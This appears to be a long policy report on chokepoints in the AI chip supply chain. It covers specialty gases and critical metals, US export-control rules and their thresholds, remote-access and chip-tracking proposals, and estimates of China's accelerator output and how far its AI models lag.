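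Fabs use tungsten hexafluoride to deposit the tungsten that carries current inside memory and logic chips. *Tungsten Hexafluoride* (Global Semi Research, 2026) reported that the gas's price had risen five-fold and that Japanese supply had been "wiped out". The newsletter attributed the price rise to Chinese controls on tungsten, a factory fire in Japan and demand from AI. Two weeks later, however, *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) found that the gas was still available, but that a fab needs 18 to 24 months to approve a new source. A manufacturer that starts looking for a second supplier only when the first one fails could therefore wait up to two years.

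#### Neon

Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of the main DUV lithography machines, while EUV machines make their light from tin. Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Prices rose more than five-fold after the invasion, but chip production hardly suffered because fabs had stocks, learned to recycle neon and found other suppliers. Any large air-separation plant with the right equipment can collect neon.

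#### Helium

Helium is much harder to replace. Fabs use it mainly for cooling, because it conducts heat well and doesn't react with anything. Chipmaking uses about 21 per cent of the world's supply, and Qatar produces about a third, according to TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026). Jackson puts the Qatari plant at only 15 per cent of world capacity.

The Iran war then disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route out of the Persian Gulf. About 30 per cent of the world's helium was still cut off in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). That figure is closer to the TechInsights estimate than to Jackson's.

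Taiwan was particularly vulnerable. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwanese chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases, the trade category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent in 2021. According to an opinion article from RealClearWire (2026), chipmakers can store only about six weeks' supply before the liquid helium warms too much. If a fab lost 88 per cent of its deliveries and found no replacement, a six-week stock would last about seven weeks.

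In principle, the remaining supply was enough for chipmakers. If 70 per cent of the world's helium was still available, they needed 30 per cent of that and could outbid most other buyers. But the helium was difficult to transport because it travels as a liquid at −269°C in containers that cost about $1 million each, and the war stranded some 200 of them near the strait.

Asian chipmakers turned to the United States, another large producer, for helium. Wang (2026) warned in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* that this could replace one dependence with another. In October the US government classed helium as a critical material. China also imports helium, since its own gas fields contain very little, and Jackson considers this dependence the biggest weakness in its supply of chip materials.

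### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China is strongest in metals, and it has at times restricted their export. It produces about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium and about 60 per cent of its refined germanium. It also controls roughly 60 per cent of rare-earth mining, more than 90 per cent of refining and close to 90 per cent of finished permanent magnets, according to the 2026 briefing *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*.

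*Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls gallium and germanium essential to high-performance chips. That claim needs some qualification for AI accelerators, whose processor dies are mostly silicon, with a little germanium in some advanced transistors. Gallium matters more in the parts around the processor, such as efficient power converters and some of the lasers that send data through optical cables. Germanium is also used in optical fibre and infrared lenses.

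Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, which a fab needs mostly for its equipment. Neodymium magnets drive precise motors and pumps, and coatings of yttrium compounds protect etching machines from the gases inside them. Fabs also use cerium oxide as a polishing powder. A shortage of magnets would delay new machines and repairs long before it stopped machines already in use.

Most of these metals are not geologically scarce. Refiners obtain gallium as a by-product of aluminium production and germanium mainly from zinc ores and coal ash, so other countries could produce more by adding equipment to existing plants. Chinese producers' low prices have discouraged them from doing so. Expanding rare earth production will take longer, because separating rare earths is difficult and polluting. According to the briefing, most projects outside China will probably not reach full scale until around 2035.

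### Why cheap inputs can stop a fab

A fab needs every one of its gases, just as it needs every type of machine. Jackson gives the example of a gas on which a fab spends only $100,000 a year, or $274 a day. A leading-edge fab can cost $20 billion. Spread over five years, that is about $11 million a day, whether or not the fab is working. Each day without the gas would therefore waste about 40,000 times the gas's daily cost, before counting lost profits.

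Spending figures hide this danger, as they do in the OECD's input-output tables. Jackson estimates that gases make up around 10 per cent of the cost of a chip's materials, while the AEI study's totals imply that spending on gases equals about 0.5 per cent of the chip industry's sales. Neither figure shows which gas would be hardest to replace.

Fabs' purchasing departments mostly push prices down rather than insure against such a loss. Contracts for specialty gases often last only a year, and because every supplier has to meet the same specification, the cheapest usually wins. Buyers therefore tend to see a more expensive second supplier as a waste of money until the first one fails.

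### Stockpiles, second sources and new plants

The AEI study describes self-sufficiency as unrealistic for the United States. It recommends buying from more places, approving second sources in advance, keeping strategic reserves of minerals and investing in selected plants.

Fabs consume these materials, so stockpiles can replace missed deliveries. Stockpiling them is also cheap, since a year's global supply of specialty gases and chemicals costs about $5 billion, as much as 25 EUV machines at $200 million each. A spare EUV machine, by contrast, would not replace the supply chain that makes them, and ASML has none to spare while its orders exceed its capacity.

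But many of the finished gases are hard to store. Helium warms up, hydrofluoric acid corrodes its container, and safety permits limit how much of a toxic gas a fab can hold. Jackson says a fab can keep only about a month's supply of hydrofluoric acid. A reserve of minerals avoids these problems, since fluorspar and tungsten keep almost indefinitely.

However, a mineral reserve is useful only to a country that can process it, since fluorspar must be turned into pure NF₃ before it can clean a machine. This is the best argument for the study's targeted investments, and Jackson criticises the US CHIPS Act for paying for fabs without securing the chemicals they need. New plants would have to compete with very cheap Chinese gas, so they would probably need subsidies or long-term orders to survive. For helium, *The Iran War Just Exposed America's Hidden AI Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah,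 2026) also recommends recovery equipment, which captures used gas so that each delivery lasts longer.

### Which countries hold these positions

The table uses the shares given above and rough judgements about storage and substitutes.

| Input | Strongest position | Main alternatives | How long stocks keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | United States | Chinese tools for some steps | Until licences expire |
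| Build-up film | Japan, about 99% of production | Small producers in Taiwan and China | Months, if cold |
| Photoresist | Japan | Merck in Germany, some US firms | Months |
| NF₃ and fluorspar | China, about 70% of fluorspar | Mexican fluorspar, Japanese gas plants | Fluorspar keeps for decades |
| Helium | United States and Qatar | Recycling | About six weeks |
| Neon | No dominant country since 2022 | Recycling, air-separation plants | Years |
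| Gallium | China, about 98% | By-product of aluminium elsewhere | Decades |
| Germanium | China, about 60% | Zinc refining elsewhere, recycling | Decades |
| Rare earths | China, over 90% of refining | Smaller refineries elsewhere | Years |

Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* argues that the United States and its allies control many lesser-known inputs to advanced chips. Their control is strong in software, film and resists, which take long experience to make well, but much weaker in minerals and the gases made from them, where China has both raw materials and cheap processing. China needs Japanese film and imported helium, and its rivals need Chinese fluorspar, gallium and rare earths, so each side can hurt the other. Taiwan and South Korea have the fabs but must import nearly all of these materials.

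Few of these materials would help a government oversee AI. Every fab uses NF₃ and helium, including those that make chips for washing machines, so gas delivery records can't be used to identify who is training a model. Build-up film is more closely tied to AI because it goes into high-performance processors, but Ajinomoto sells it to substrate makers, not directly to chip companies. Companies involved in chip design know far more, since NVIDIA knows which companies order its accelerators and EDA suppliers know which companies have licensed the tools for designing competing chips.

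## How governments turn a chokepoint into rules and oversight

A government that has mapped the chip supply chain knows which companies could stop or report a sale. To compel those companies to act, it needs a rule precise enough for an exporter's staff to apply to an individual shipment. So far, governments have mostly used export controls, which require a company to get permission before sending goods, software or know-how abroad.

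In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these controls. Steinfeld explains in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that some depend on the product, some on who will receive it and some on whether a military will use it. The bureau also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and people who can receive specified goods only under a licence. It can add a name without first consulting the public, and it hears appeals against its own licence refusals. Courts tend to defer to the government on national security. Officials who find a chokepoint can therefore act on it quickly, with few outside checks on how well they have written the rule.

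### Defining the controlled chip

The American control list gives each kind of product a number. Advanced chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them come under 4A090. The main test for a chip is its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the score is about the same whichever format the maker quotes. NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator from 2020, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and scores 4,992, just above the 4,800 threshold for the strictest category. Rubin's training rate is 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives a score of 140,000, about 29 times the threshold.

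A fixed limit gives chipmakers a reason to design products that fall just below it. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips, and NVIDIA soon sold a version of the A100 with slower links. A year later the bureau dropped the link test and added one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now falls into the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the limit by wiring together many small, dense chips.

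Machines need different tests, and the US rule for DUV lithography uses physical measurements. It applies to machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align successive layers very accurately, which includes immersion machines but not older ones. The rule therefore doesn't rely on node names such as "3 nm", which aren't physical measurements.

### Who needs a licence

A chip above the limit can still go to many countries without a licence. The exporter has to ask where the chip is going, who will own it and how they will use it.

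The strictest rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. They also cover companies headquartered in those places, even when the goods are going elsewhere. If a Chinese company orders accelerators for a data centre in Norway, the exporter needs the same licence as for a shipment to Shanghai. The law firm note *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that the bureau issued guidance in May 2026 to remind exporters of this requirement, which dates from November 2023.

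Some rules apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. US regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such a use is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking about the use.

### Following a foreign-made chip

TSMC makes most of the world's accelerators in Taiwan, and many of them never pass through an American port. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to such goods. It covers certain products made abroad directly from American technology or software, and products from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of American technology, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024). Steinfeld counted eight versions of the rule in 2025. Some target a kind of equipment, and others target particular companies, such as Huawei.

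Suppose a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent designs an accelerator and orders it from TSMC. The chip performs 500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It goes through the version of the rule for advanced computing like this:

1. American technology. The designers used Synopsys software, and TSMC's fab contains American etching and inspection machines. Either could be enough to make the chip a direct product of American technology.
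2. Performance. The chip's TPP is 500 × 16 = 8,000, well above 4,800, so it belongs in the strictest category.
3. Destination. This version of the rule now applies to shipments anywhere in the world, so US regulations cover the chip.
4. Licence. The customer's parent company is Chinese, so TSMC needs permission from Washington before it can send the chip from Taiwan to Singapore.

Although no American company is selling anything here, TSMC has good reason to comply because its fabs depend on American machines, spare parts and software. If a British company with no Chinese owner had ordered the same chip for its own use in Britain, the first three answers would be the same, but TSMC would normally not need a licence.

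The second step depends on information that a dishonest designer could falsify. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore put more responsibility on foundries and packaging contractors. They must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest category and is meant for data centres, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the foundry or packager can show otherwise. One way to do so is to show that the chip has a low transistor count, which a packager can check more easily than its speed.

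American parts can also bring a foreign product under US rules. Normally this happens only when controlled American content exceeds a set share of the product's value, often 25 per cent. For some chipmaking equipment the bureau has cut the share to zero, so a single American component is enough.

### The main US changes since 2022

Before 2022 the United States mostly restricted individual Chinese companies, such as Huawei in 2019 and the foundry SMIC in 2020. The main changes since then are these:

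- In October 2022 the bureau imposed what Steinfeld describes as effectively an embargo on technology for making advanced chips and supercomputers in China. It also barred Americans from helping certain Chinese fabs.
- In October 2023 it revised the chip thresholds, extended the licence requirement to all 22 embargoed countries and Macau, and introduced the head-office test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* also lists new warning signs for foundries to look for.
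- In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and the software keys that unlock design tools. The rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), created two more versions of the foreign direct product rule. The bureau put over 140 names on the Entity List at the same time.
- In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators that also covered the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
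- In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own. It suspended the change that November for a year, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).
- In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for some accelerators bound for China, up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200.
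- In November 2026 it restricted data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) attaches unusually detailed conditions to a licence. A seller may ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers, and it must show that the exports will not take foundry capacity away from American buyers. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the applicant must list remote users based in, or owned from, China and seven other places. These conditions serve all three aims of a supply-chain review, since they protect American supply, limit China's and let the government see who is using the chips.

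In early December 2026, exporters needed licences to send advanced accelerators to China and the other embargoed countries, to a wider group of countries that the United States considers a security or weapons-proliferation risk, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau added the last five in November because it thought buyers there were more likely than usual to pass chips on. American-owned companies in those five countries could still receive accelerators without a licence if the exporter reported the transaction. Controls on memory, design software and chipmaking equipment were also in force, but the repealed rule's licence requirement for exporting model weights no longer applied.

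### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent accelerators that it was not allowed to buy. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model on machines in Malaysia without breaking US export rules.

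The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, according to a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule regulates the hardware and leaves the old definition of an export mostly unchanged. An exporter needs a licence to send accelerators to any data centre in the world if it knows the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose head office or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau.

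"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). That equals about 760 of NVIDIA's older H100s. It also equals roughly one rack of Rubin GPUs, or 86 GPUs at the training rate and 60 at the higher inference rate. At their peak rate, 86 Rubin GPUs would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A customer under the limit can do a lot with a finished model but would struggle to train a leading one.

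The rule counts data centres that share resources over a network together, so operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between sites. Signing up a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived is a change of use, which also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A customer that rented 50 GPUs from each of ten unrelated companies might be harder to catch, though training one model across ten such sites would be slow and awkward.

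The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The exemption could be difficult to police because the same accelerators can switch between running a shopping site's recommendations and training a language model. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the bureau's statements about earlier data-centre deals contestable, so parts of the rule may be disputed. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

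### The defence bill

Congress may soon add to these rules. Legislators often attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress passes one every year. By October 2026 the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) covers both. The House's final version contains three chip bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The newspaper expected Congress to pass them within days, but they were not yet law on 9 December.

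The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of NVIDIA Blackwell-class accelerators to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported accelerators. The Match Act aims to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. China's government denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

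In 2025 a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, had support in Congress, but NVIDIA led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove it from that year's defence bill. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also includes a section on a study of the Defense Department's own semiconductor requirements, so a new review would begin alongside the new rules.

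### Why the Netherlands and Japan have to cooperate

Chinese fabs also buy machines from Dutch and Japanese companies. If the United States alone stopped selling etching machines to China, Japan's Tokyo Electron could take many of the orders. American firms would lose that revenue without much effect on Chinese fabs.

In principle, Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to stop the foreign companies too. But the US legal claim depends on American parts and technology, which a manufacturer could gradually replace. Enforcement is also much harder from a distance, since American officials can't stop a machine at a Dutch airport. Machines already in China need spare parts and visiting engineers, so cooperation from the manufacturer's home government matters for years after a sale.

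Japan and the Netherlands have introduced their own controls, which the Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Infrastructure* cites among the main examples of AI-related export controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for advanced immersion lithography machines that September. When the United States extended its controls over foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from more than thirty countries, including these two. This meant allies that wrote similar rules could keep control of their own licensing. The Match Act would put more pressure on these allies.

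### Rules for oversight

An export licence specifies where a chip may go, but a government that wants to know who is training powerful AI also has to know where the chip is after export and who is using it. Most proposals for tracking this are not yet law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences based on performance, destination and head office | US law |
| Foundry checks on chip designers | US law |
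| Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | US law |
| Location checks on exported accelerators | US bill |
| Licences to operate advanced GPUs | Planned bill |
| General reporting by cloud providers | US proposal of 2024, not adopted |
| International register of chip owners | Research |
| Chip accounting and treaty verification | Research |

#### Registers of chip ownership

A register would record each accelerator's serial number, owner and location. The manufacturer would enter new chips, and the buyer and seller would both report every later sale, so that if one failed to report, the other's report would reveal it. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register. Export licences and the new reporting requirement for American-owned sites already give the US government some of this information, but only for certain destinations.

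Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one, such as 300 at a site with 10,000 registered accelerators. If more than 1 per cent of the registered chips were missing, the chance of finding all 300 in place would be at most 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But 1 per cent of the chips at a very large site is still a lot, and a random sample can't reveal accelerators that nobody registered.

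#### Reporting by cloud providers

Cloud companies know who pays for their machines and how many each customer uses. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report large AI training runs. The rule had not been finalized a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

The November 2026 rule indirectly brings back some of the same checks. To know whether it needs a licence, a data centre has to find out who owns its customers and add up how much computing power they use. But the rule concerns Chinese ownership, so an American or British company could train a dangerous model without triggering it. This makes the rule much better suited to leverage over China than to general oversight of AI.

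#### Location checks

The Chip Security Act would allow several ways of checking where a chip is, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Inspectors could visit, companies could sign statements, or the chip could respond to a signal when it comes online.

The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits and sends it back. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by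 delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key or leaving the chip near the server.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing and NVIDIA did not comment, so the claim rests on Foster's account. NVIDIA already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, so a basic location check seems quite practical.

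A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what, so a chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if a Chinese company were renting it. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the chip could connect. That would give the licensing authority far more power over ordinary users, including the power to refuse them a licence.

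#### Verifying an international agreement

Two governments might agree not to train models above a certain size. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise, but neither would want foreign inspectors to copy its models. They could begin by declaring their data centres and letting inspectors count the chips. To show what the chips were doing, each government could have its machines save occasional digital fingerprints of a model during training. Inspectors could later rerun a short part of the training in a secure room and check whether it produced the same fingerprints.

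Such checks work only at declared sites, so an agreement would also need a way to find undeclared accelerators. Barnett's proposal for mutual inspection depends on finding them, and one way to do so is to count chips at the factory.

### Counting the chips

Companies at different stages of the supply chain keep separate records, and inspectors could compare them. Take an invented case in which a foundry reports that it processed 10,000 accelerator wafers in three months, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 80 per cent. Each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as Rubin does:

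10,000 × 60 × 0.8 = 480,000 working dies

480,000 ÷ 2 = 240,000 accelerators

240,000 × 8 = 1,920,000 memory stacks

Suppose the memory makers report selling 2,160,000 stacks for this accelerator. The extra 240,000 would supply another 30,000 accelerators, so someone may have made undeclared dies. If these accelerators matched Rubin, 30,000 running at peak rate could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just over a day.

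There could be innocent reasons for the gap. The packaging plant may have built up its stock in case of a shortage. It uses about 148,000 stacks a week, so one extra week's supply would explain more than half the gap. If 2 per cent of the stacks were faulty, replacing them would account for another 39,000. Inspectors could check both explanations by counting the warehouse stock and the returned parts. If both were right, about 53,000 stacks would still be unexplained, enough for some 6,600 accelerators. Those stacks might have gone into test samples or a different product.

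The foundry may also have got its yield wrong. At 90 per cent, the same wafers would give 540,000 dies, enough for 270,000 accelerators, which matches the memory sales exactly. This could be an honest mistake, because yields change as engineers fix problems, but inspectors would still have to find the additional 60,000 dies. Failed packaging would not explain the surplus memory, because each failure uses up two dies along with eight stacks. A 5 per cent failure rate would instead reduce the number of accelerators shipped to 228,000.

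A shortfall in memory sales would also need explaining. If the memory makers reported selling only 1,760,000 stacks, that would be enough for 220,000 accelerators, with 40,000 dies left over. Those dies might be in storage, or the plant might have used memory bought earlier. Someone might also have sent the dies to an undeclared plant with another source of memory.

This method is much better at finding large diversions than small ones. An error of one percentage point in the yield changes the total by 3,000 accelerators, enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in eleven days. The method also can't detect smuggling after the accelerators leave the factory, because the die and memory records would still agree. To detect that smuggling, inspectors would have to compare factory shipments with a register of owners, and allow for chips in transit, spares and broken units.

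The records are also spread across Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If all three governments cooperated, they could account for most of the world's advanced accelerators. They could count Huawei's accelerators, which Chinese foundries make, only if China agreed to report them.

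## What has happened when governments used chip chokepoints

The largest test of chip chokepoints began in October 2022, when the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Four years later, Chinese companies produce only a few per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA, yet their best models trail American ones by months. China has also used its own chokepoints, which stopped factories within weeks.

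### How many accelerators China makes

Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. NVIDIA will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, and each is far more powerful. Epoch AI compares them in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak computing power as a multiple of that of NVIDIA's H100. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and NVIDIA's to 23 million, so Huawei's total computing power is less than 4 per cent of NVIDIA's. The figure could be as high as 6 per cent at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

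Epoch AI based its estimate on how much memory Huawei could obtain from each source and how many chips that memory would fill. Other researchers' estimates are lower. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* gives an average of 390,000 H200-equivalents, which the think tank CNAS calculated from various estimates. Hudson Institute's *AI American Dream* cites a range from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, in units of NVIDIA's newer B300. The H200 has the same peak rate as the H100. A B300 is equivalent to about 3.4 H100s, judging by its peak rate on 4-bit numbers.

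| Estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 | As published | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 |
| CNAS average | 390,000 H200-equivalents | About 390,000 |
| Institute for Progress | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | About 210,000–550,000 |

The highest estimate of Huawei's output is about four times the lowest. But the Institute for Progress puts American output at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 23.5 million H100-equivalents, which is very close to Epoch AI's figure for NVIDIA. On any of these estimates, Huawei makes between 1 and 4 per cent as much.

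Peak arithmetic rates overstate the performance of Huawei's chips in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than NVIDIA's and leaves more of the chip idle. But they also understate the chips' value for running models, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. If Huawei's newest memory-rich chip sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a $40,000 NVIDIA B300.

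### Chinese memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted their sale in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year breaks down as follows:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
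|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16 per cent of the chips use Chinese HBM. Half use a slower memory that is better suited to processing a user's prompt than to generating the answer.

Even 240,000 could be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Huawei has admitted it can't meet demand, though it also brought the training version of its next chip forward by three quarters, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

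Chinese HBM production should grow quickly. CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to it at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI used those figures to estimate what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, and split its disadvantage into two parts:

| | NVIDIA's advantage in usable HBM | NVIDIA's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
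| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | About 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | About 100× |

By 2028, China would have solved much of its memory problem, but NVIDIA's chips would have improved so much that Huawei's output would still be around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's. The forecast depends on CXMT finishing its factories and NVIDIA keeping to its schedule. Still, NVIDIA's output remains more than twenty times Huawei's across Epoch AI's whole range of uncertainty.

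### Chinese fabrication and lithography

SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes its most advanced chips with multiple patterning on DUV machines. This has worked better than some people in Washington expected. In August 2023, less than a year after the October 2022 controls, Huawei launched a phone with a "7 nm" processor that SMIC had made.

SMIC has since improved the process, but it now fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with roughly 224 million for the TSMC process NVIDIA uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead until 2030.

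Huawei has also had to design its chips around SMIC's yields. Its main accelerator in 2025 used two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. The 2026 model relies much more on SMIC and uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula gives a yield of 26 per cent for the larger die and 45 per cent for the smaller, which shows why Huawei might accept a smaller chip.

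China is probably years away from making chips with its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI expects nothing usable until after 2030. ASML took many years to get from a prototype to reliable production, though a Chinese team has the advantage of knowing that the approach works.

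### How much compute China has

Accelerators last for years, and Chinese companies also import, rent and smuggle foreign ones, so China has far more compute than its yearly production suggests. Estimates of the total differ mostly in what they include.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates, from customs records and domestic production figures, that about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

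ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts Western chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud, and estimates a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total. A second ChinaTalk analyst ignored chip sales, estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for their work, and got 2.8 million. The two analysts did not share their numbers beforehand, but the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and the analyst who made it concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

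China's largest sites are also small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Yet the Huawei site, running at its peak rate, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a week. The controls have left China with much less compute than the United States, but with plenty to train a very capable model.

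### How far Chinese models lag

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests and placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

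Other measures show a smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that the top American and Chinese models differed by 2.7 per cent in Stanford University's AI Index. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages and app interfaces. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said K3 had "all but erased" the American lead.

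These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a small difference in scores can take months to close and a model can lead in one skill while trailing in others. The seven-month average is probably the best single guide because it covers many tests over several years.

China has about a tenth of the compute but is only seven months behind, partly because training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer who reaches it seven months after the leader needs about half as much compute as the leader did. If it falls tenfold a year, the later developer needs about a quarter. Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models (distillation) and used American chips rented abroad or smuggled into China.

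Recent events suggest that rented chips matter a great deal. Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. Without overseas compute, it expects that interval to double to at least a year, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large deals and may leave Moonshot with some access.

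The same report shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chips. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. One source partly attributed the delay to OpenAI's and Anthropic's better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. A few days earlier, Z.AI had released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says can match models about three to four times its size because of a new design. A shortage of chips may therefore also be pushing Chinese engineers towards more efficient methods.

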